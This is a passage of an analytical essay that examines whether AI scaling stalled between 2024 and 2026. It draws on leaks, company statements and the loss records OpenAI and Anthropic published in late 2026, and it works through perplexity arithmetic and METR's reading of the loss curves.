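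One leaked detail can be roughly compared with the scaling law. Dataconomy reported that Orion had reached GPT-4's level after 20 per cent of its training, and argued that the other 80 per cent was unlikely to add much. Suppose that OpenAI gave Orion ten times GPT-4's compute and, for both models, split the compute between model size and data as the Chinchilla formula recommends. If GPT-4's excess loss is set to 1, 0.45 of it comes from limited model size and 0.55 from limited data. Orion's larger size reduces the first part to 0.32, so Orion matches GPT-4 once its loss from limited data has fallen to 0.68. That takes 46 per cent as many tokens as GPT-4 was trained on, or about 13 per cent of Orion's training data.

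A real run would catch up somewhat later than that, because the learning rate is still high early in training, so matching GPT-4 at 20 per cent looks fairly normal. The remaining 80 per cent should cut the excess loss by about another 24 per cent, which is most of the benefit of a tenfold step. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's employees judged the model's performance, not its loss, but the leak doesn't support the idea of a plateau.

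### Marcus's reading and the laboratories' denials

In *CONFIRMED* (November 2024), Marcus treated the leaks as proof, relying on a post by an editor of The Information and a remark by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that the industry was adding graphics processors at the same rate without getting "the intelligent improvements". An essay in Fortune (2025) also traces the first signs of a wall to leaks from people like Andreessen. His remark is hard to test because "the same rate" is ambiguous and he didn't say how he was measuring intelligence. A power law predicts smaller gains if he meant the same number of extra processors each year, but the remark is more worrying if he meant the same multiple.

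*Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, a *TIME* article (Booth, 2024), quotes Marcus making the stronger claim that the companies had based predictions on what they thought were mathematical laws and "the systems are not meeting them". Marcus had no loss data to support his claim that the systems had fallen short of such a law.

The companies denied it without publishing any data either. Sam Altman posted that "there is no wall". Windows Central quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as seeing no evidence that the scaling laws had begun to stop, though he expected them to eventually. An Anthropic spokesperson told Booth that the company had seen no signs of "deviations from scaling laws". This was the only denial specific enough to contradict Marcus. It is compatible with the leak about Claude 3.5 Opus, because a model's loss can fall as the scaling laws predict while its scores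 fall short of what people expected from a model of that size.

Nearly everyone quoted had something to gain. Booth points out that a slowdown could frighten investors in the large developers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had just founded a company with less money and computing power than its rivals when he said that gains from bigger models had plateaued. Although he gave no figures, his testimony deserves more weight than Andreessen's, because he had been one of the strongest believers in scaling and had seen OpenAI's work from the inside.

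Some speakers at a conference that month gave a more careful version of the pessimistic view. Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley* reports that Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, said pretraining on huge amounts of internet text had "genuinely hit a wall" but progress in AI had not. Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks thought ever-larger models were too expensive to be practical, whether or not there was a wall. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with Wang and said he had seen nothing out of character with the previous ten years. Anthropic had pointed Bloomberg's reporters to a podcast in which he called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain.

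Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, gave Booth a simpler explanation. From talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, he had the impression that they had expected the next models to be able to write a PhD thesis. He also noted that GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, and that repeating that jump would take up to a million processors, more than any cluster then had. The press was therefore comparing Orion with a jump that no company could yet repeat by scaling alone.

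### GPT-4.5 in February 2025

In February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5. Before the release, Marcus argued in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that the model had probably never met the expectations implied by the scaling laws, because otherwise OpenAI would have called it GPT-5.

The name GPT-4.5 may simply reflect OpenAI's numbering convention. The computing engineer Glenn Lockwood collected quotations from a conversation among the people who built the model. One said that each whole number in the GPT series stood for about 100 times more compute, and another said that the team had been aiming for a tenfold increase. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase is half of a hundredfold one, which gives 4.5.

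The team also said that the test loss was predictable and that lowering it had given the model more common sense and a better grasp of nuance. They measured the loss on OpenAI's internal code, which they knew wasn't in the training data. They said that for some kinds of data they were now "much more data bound" than compute bound, and that they expected future progress to come from many small gains in data efficiency, of 10 or 20 per cent each. These statements come from the model's makers, but they concern the loss directly, unlike the leaks of the previous November.

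Lockwood nevertheless calls GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" because, he says, the model was not very interesting and nobody cared about it. It cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and 10 times as much per output token, and a customer could sensibly refuse to pay for the difference. That is a serious commercial failure and evidence against scaling as a business plan at those prices, but not against the scaling law. OpenAI didn't publish a loss for GPT-4.5 until November 2026, so outsiders couldn't check the team's account at the time.

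### GPT-5 in August 2025

People had been waiting for GPT-5 for more than two years when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and many were underwhelmed. Some users were also upset that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which it later brought back. These reactions weren't based on measurements of the model's loss.

OpenAI's naming convention implied that GPT-5 would use 100 times the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and more of the effort had gone into reinforcement learning. OpenAI hadn't tried a hundredfold increase in pretraining, so GPT-5's reception isn't evidence of what one would have done. People who judged the model by short conversations may also have missed some of the improvement, since small gains on each step show up mainly in long tasks.

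### The Stanford AI100 report of November 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report appeared on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026) reproduces the panel's 12 main conclusions in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. In the first, the panel credits scaling with the most important advances of the past five years and says that scaling is "running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and using more compute when models answer.

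Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, gives two reasons, a shortage of new, high-quality text and the excessive cost of compute for frontier models. Both limit what developers can put into training. They don't show that a given amount of data and compute now produces a worse model than the law predicts, so it is a mistake to read "running out of road" as meaning that the curve has flattened. The panel's concern is closer to Ord's, that somebody has to pay for each tenfold step.

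The panel didn't forecast stagnation either. Its last conclusion is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), a talk about the report, ends with the question of why the field's insiders underestimated in 2021 how far scaling would go.

It is less clear how tight the limits are. The supply of computing power is still growing, though more slowly than in 2023. The shortage of text is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, so at least one developer has found a way to keep improving pretraining, whether with more data, better data or better methods.

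### How the forecasts fared

Marcus told Booth in November 2024 that "it seems like we are stuck". Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it to 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, ahead of the earlier trend. The general forecast of stagnation was wrong, but the index mostly reflects language models, so it can't settle the question about image generators in the Computerphile video.

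The narrower forecasts were more accurate. Marcus predicted in February 2025 that OpenAI would stop relying on pure scaling and turn to longer reasoning and synthetic data, and reasoning did become central to its models. He also wrote that AI would continue without pure scaling. Wang's distinction between pretraining and overall progress described the following year quite well, since OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their loss fell only slowly. It fit 2026 less well, because the loss began to fall about seven times as fast. OpenAI got past the wall within two years, so the wall was probably a shortage of data, compute or ideas.

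The index combines test scores without separating the causes of improvement, so it supports only a rough estimate of how much of the rise came from methods other than larger pretraining. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures was two to three times as fast among reasoning models as before them. If pretraining and routine improvements alone would have kept progress at the old pace, they explain between a third and a half of the rise, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning explain the rest.

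That probably overstates the contribution of larger pretraining before 2026, because the old pace already included gains from better data and better training after pretraining. For 2026, it may understate the contribution. A fair guess is that other methods produced half to two-thirds of the gains over the whole period, though the true share could be much higher or lower. Someone who looked only at pretraining in late 2024 would have missed most of the progress that followed. The index does not prove that larger pretraining kept working.

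| Report | What was measured | Axes | Compared with | What it showed | Evidence of a missed law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udandarao and colleagues, 2024 | Image models' scores on each concept | Linear score, logarithmic number of training images | Rarer concepts in the same model | Ordinary diminishing returns | None |
| Marcus, April 2024 | Scores on MMLU and Connections | Linear score, successive models | Jumps between earlier models | Partly a score ceiling, partly a slow year | None |
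| TechCentral on Orion, November 2024 | Internal tests, including coding | No chart | OpenAI's target and the jump to GPT-4 | Unmet expectation, perhaps from a data shortage | Anonymous testimony, no losses |
| TechCentral on Claude 3.5 Opus, November 2024 | Internal evaluations | No chart | The gain its size and cost seemed to warrant | A shortfall in scores | The closest case, but no losses |
| Lockwood on GPT-4.5 | Price and users' impressions | No chart | Hopes for a much better model | Unmet expectation | None; the team called its loss predictable |
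| Reception of GPT-5, August 2025 | Users' impressions | No chart | The jump to GPT-4 | Unmet expectation | None |
| Smith on AI100, November 2026 | Availability of data and compute | No chart of returns | The past five years of scaling | Limits on inputs | None |

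## The loss records OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026

People argued about a scaling wall in 2024 and 2025 almost entirely without loss figures, because the companies kept them secret. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026. Pachocki wrote that doing so gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures, including loss-based limits on development. Anthropic published a loss curve twelve days later.

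OpenAI's record gives the loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but has not yet had any reinforcement learning. The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase, held out of the training data. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team had also tested on OpenAI's code, and preferred it to public benchmarks, whose questions had often appeared in models' training data.

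overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, and 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) adds the one for an unreleased model. The last two columns follow from the loss.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing new mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
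| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reproduces some of these pairings, such as a loss of 0.99 with the fluent conversation of the first ChatGPT. But Pachocki made all these pairings in hindsight. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The forecast of new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify them.

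### What a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means

Perplexity fell 14 per cent, from 2.48 to 2.14, between GPT-4 and the model with the new mathematics. That sounds like very little for about three and a half years of work.

The same fall looks enormous when measured over a whole passage. A model gives a passage of n tokens a probability of e^(−n × loss), where the loss is its average over that passage. For 100 tokens with the average losses in the table,

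e^(−76) / e^(−91) = e^15 ≈ 3.3 million

So a typical 100-token passage of OpenAI's code is about three million times more probable under the later model. Both probabilities are still tiny, about 3 × 10^(−40) and 10^(−33), because a programmer could have written so many other things.

Neither figure is the true size of the improvement. The second depends on the length of the passage. The factor is 4.5 for ten tokens and about 10^65 for a thousand, so a writer could get almost any number by choosing the length. Another option is to count the bits needed to store the passage, which follows Pachocki's description of pretraining as training a compressor. A perfect compression scheme built on GPT-4 would need about 131 bits for the 100 tokens, and one built on the later model about 110, a saving of 16 per cent.

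None of these units measures how much more often the model writes a working program. The factor of three million applies to reproducing one particular passage exactly, but a programming task usually has many acceptable solutions.

### Why a chart against date cannot test the scaling law

Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased model, and placed the break between the lines in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR, which published the analysis, now puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

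The range is wide partly because the first line fits the record before 2026 poorly. The line falls by about 0.07 over a little more than three years, which is no more than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. The record has an early drop, a long stretch with little change between most models, and a second drop of about 0.12 in nine months. The second line can't continue for long, because at 0.156 a year the loss would fall from 0.732 to zero in less than five years, and no model can predict every token a programmer writes.

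The horizontal axis is the release date. If compute grew by the same factor every year, a date axis would be equivalent to a logarithmic compute axis, because each year would be an equal step in log compute. Under the scaling law, the curve would then gradually flatten. OpenAI's curve gets steeper, so either compute growth was far from steady or something besides compute changed.

Two hypothetical developers show why a chart of loss against date can't distinguish a plateau from a period without compute growth. The first trains a model with 10^24 FLOP each year from 2023 to 2025, then one with 10^26 in 2026. On the example curve, its excess loss stays at 0.24 for three years and then drops to 0.12, as the power law predicts. The second uses 10^24 FLOP in 2023, 10^25 in 2024 and 10^26 in 2025, but its excess loss is 0.24 every time. In 2026 it discovers a better method and reaches 0.12 without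 more compute. Their charts of loss against date are identical, although only the second developer hit a plateau.

The plot against training FLOP that Raschka wanted would tell these two developers apart, but it wouldn't be a clean test for OpenAI. A scaling law describes models trained by one recipe, and OpenAI's methods changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026. Better methods could put the later models below an old law's curve and hide a true plateau. A clean test would need models of several sizes, trained by the same recipe, at both ends of the period.

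It is possible to work backwards and ask how fast compute would have to grow for the law to produce METR's two slopes. If compute grows by a factor g every year, the loss falls each year at a rate of

α × ln(g) × excess loss

where α is the scaling exponent. The table uses the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, an excess loss measured from 0.91 before the break and from 0.83, roughly the middle of the later range, after it. The growth is in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra FLOP.

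| Assumed loss floor | Cut in excess loss from 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute needed for that cut | Yearly growth before February 2026 | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 6 times | 1.3 times | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 37% | 19 times | 1.4 times | 22 times |
| 0.6 | 48% | 73 times | 1.6 times | 82 times |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the exponent for its code, and even OpenAI is uncertain about the floor. Pachocki lists that uncertainty among the problems with using loss as a limit, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The figures after the break are therefore very rough. Those before it are more useful because they barely depend on the floor. On those figures, effective compute for pretraining would have grown by only 1.3 to 1.6 times a year, compared with twelvefold growth for the industry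 in Ord's figures. Either OpenAI was scaling up its base models very slowly or it was getting much less from scaling than the law predicts.

### Explaining the flat stretch and the drop

The first possibility is more likely. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used the computing power it had built up for a quick series of larger runs. The timing fits, because gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

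gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of the analysis. That seems a fair complaint about a chart that many readers will take as a sign of AI speeding up its own development. A company that falls behind for two years and catches up in one will produce the same bend.

The best evidence for this account is GPT-4.5, the one model of the flat period for which OpenAI greatly increased pretraining. Its team had aimed for ten times the compute. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that it scored about the same as GPT-5.5, a model from after the break, whereas GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4. The loss fell when OpenAI did a much larger pretraining run, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau where more compute brings no improvement. OpenAI then went back to smaller base models, presumably because GPT-4.5 was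 so expensive to run, and the loss rose again.

Determining whether GPT-4.5 improved as much as the scaling law predicts would require the compute used for both models and an estimate of the loss floor, in addition to the loss record. A moderate shortfall from a lack of fresh data, of the kind hinted at in the 2024 leaks, remains possible.

Better algorithms probably account for a good part of the drop in 2026. Brockman's remark implies this, and a disclosure from Anthropic makes it more plausible. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less (凤凰网, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). Ord estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A fivefold increase in compute would cut the excess loss by only 22 per cent at the Chinchilla exponent, so most of the improvement from GPT-4 to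 those models must come from better methods and data, or from training after pretraining. OpenAI may have relied more on raw compute.

Changing the tokenizer could explain some of the flat stretch but hardly any of the drop. GPT-4o's tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary of GPT-4's. A larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer, longer tokens, and each is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer produces 5 per cent fewer tokens for the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart leaves out an improvement of about 0.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which is large compared with the 0.07 fall in METR's first line. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

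Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but says it is possible, since OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small. A small sample matters less here than in an opinion poll because every model predicts the same text. An unusually easy passage lowers all the losses together, so its effect largely cancels out when the models are compared.

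Using code as the test text is a more serious concern. Companies now emphasize programming more when they train models, and a model that has read more code will predict code better even if it has improved at nothing else. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from choices such as how much code to put in the training mix.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the objection on models with downloadable weights. He measured their losses on nine datasets, grouped into web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three groups were strongly correlated, and his main result didn't depend on which he used. This makes it less likely that code is misleading in general. But it doesn't rule out a sudden shift in OpenAI's own training mix in early 2026, which could have made loss fall more steeply on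 code than on other text. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

On balance, slow growth in pretraining explains the flat stretch, perhaps with some contribution from the tokenizer, and larger runs and accumulated research together explain the drop. How much each contributed to the drop will remain unknown until OpenAI publishes its compute figures.

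### Rising scores at an unchanged loss

Test scores can stay flat while the loss falls, and they can also rise while the loss hardly changes. In OpenAI's record, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). 凤凰网 gives two more scores from Anthropic's reply to OpenAI.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
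|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly equal to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | Almost equal to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly equal to GPT-4o | 149 |

The sources disagree about which scale the scores use. 凤凰网 describes them as Anthropic's internal scores, while Techkoll reports that Anthropic used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) among its measures. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI frontier trend of 16.6 points a year. If a point is worth about the same on both scales, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to about 16 months of progress at that rate, but OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart.

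GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run lowered its loss and raised its score 10 points above GPT-4o's, but o1 gained 15.5 points with almost no change in loss. Ranking these models by loss alone would put GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 12 points below the most capable one.

OpenAI measures the loss of the base model before reinforcement learning, so two products trained from one base model have the same loss by definition, even if one reasons much better than the other. overfeed.news also reports Pachocki's point that a chain of reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. In the test, the model must predict the next token of a programmer's file without a chance to work anything out first.

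AI progressed rapidly during the flat stretch of OpenAI's loss chart. Reasoning models arrived in those months, and most of Epoch AI's capability measures began to rise faster. An outsider who had seen the chart in the summer of 2025 might well have announced that AI had stalled.

Ivanov estimated how much of this progress happens at a fixed loss. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He corrected their losses for differences between tokenizers and fitted

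ECI = a − b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the number of points gained per year by models with the same loss, was estimated at 6.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best models with downloadable weights improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52 per cent of that pace would remain if the loss did not fall. The formula explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

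The release date is a proxy for everything other than the loss that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning and any tuning of models to the benchmarks in the index. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 in 11 months, or about 24 points a year, suggests that their rate of improvement was once much higher. But that gain includes the jump from the arrival of reasoning models, which Ivanov's sample leaves out because every model in it already reasons. His figure is the better guide to ordinary years. It also roughly agrees with the estimate from Epoch AI's trends that half to two-thirds of recent gains came from methods other than larger pretraining.

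### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's record came with an article by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to basing a limit on loss, but two of his objections also affect how to read the charts.

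The first is that loss doesn't capture the capability gains from reinforcement learning. Techkoll quotes him as saying that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability but barely changed loss.

His second objection is that a developer can make the loss worse without making the model any weaker. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. Such a model could be extremely capable, but it gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single such token makes the average loss infinite. Milder versions would be harder to spot. If one token in every hundred gets a probability of 0.0001 where another model would give it 0.5, the average loss rises by 0.085, slightly more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A harmless quirk in how a company formats its training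 text could accidentally have a similar effect. Small differences in loss between models trained in different ways are therefore somewhat suspect.

METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. OpenAI's acceleration is less likely to be purely an artefact of its data, because a second company saw some acceleration on a different dataset. Anthropic's earlier progress also suggests that developers in general could still improve pretraining in 2024 and 2025, and that the flat stretch had more to do with OpenAI than with a limit on scaling.

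The two curves use different text, so they can't show which company has the better base model. Pachocki had also listed comparison between laboratories as a problem. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily assemble a shared test set, which would solve most of the problem.

The two companies' capability scores also began rising faster at different times, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a late addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread. The slope of OpenAI's ECI scores roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Many people credit the second change to AI agents helping with AI research, but nostalgebraist asks why the cause shouldn't simply be that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

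Together with the loss curves, this suggests that OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning early and stopped improving its pretraining, then returned to pretraining in 2026. Anthropic seems to have kept improving its pretraining throughout and got its big gain from reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI. This account relies on sparse data, and the help from AI agents could also have mattered.

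### Why the capability indices show no break in 2026

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index has a break in early 2026. This is puzzling if OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast at that point, since capability scores might be expected to rise faster too.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that had less review than METR's full reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in the quality of their base model and in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can score higher even if its loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so this skill raises a model's score, but the loss does not measure it. METR thinks the balance between the two sources of improvement has shifted over time at OpenAI.

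This explains the years before 2026 well, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows, but it explains 2026 itself less well. If scores depend on both the base model and the use of tokens, and the base model suddenly improves much faster, scores can stay on trend only if progress in using tokens slows at about the same time. OpenAI could have caused that slowdown by moving researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but it would be a convenient coincidence if the two changes canceled out so neatly.

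Another possible explanation is that some of the benefit has not reached the scores yet, because developers need time to build reinforcement learning on top of a new base model. The steep part of the record also covers only about nine months, and a few noisy scores from that period could easily hide a moderate change in slope. Or the drop in loss on OpenAI's code may overstate the general improvement, which would bring back a weaker version of Ord's worry.

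Scores at a small, fixed budget of output tokens would test METR's explanation. If it is right, these scores should depend mostly on the base model. For OpenAI's models, they should therefore have risen slowly until early 2026 and much faster after that, even though the scores at unlimited budgets show no break in trend.
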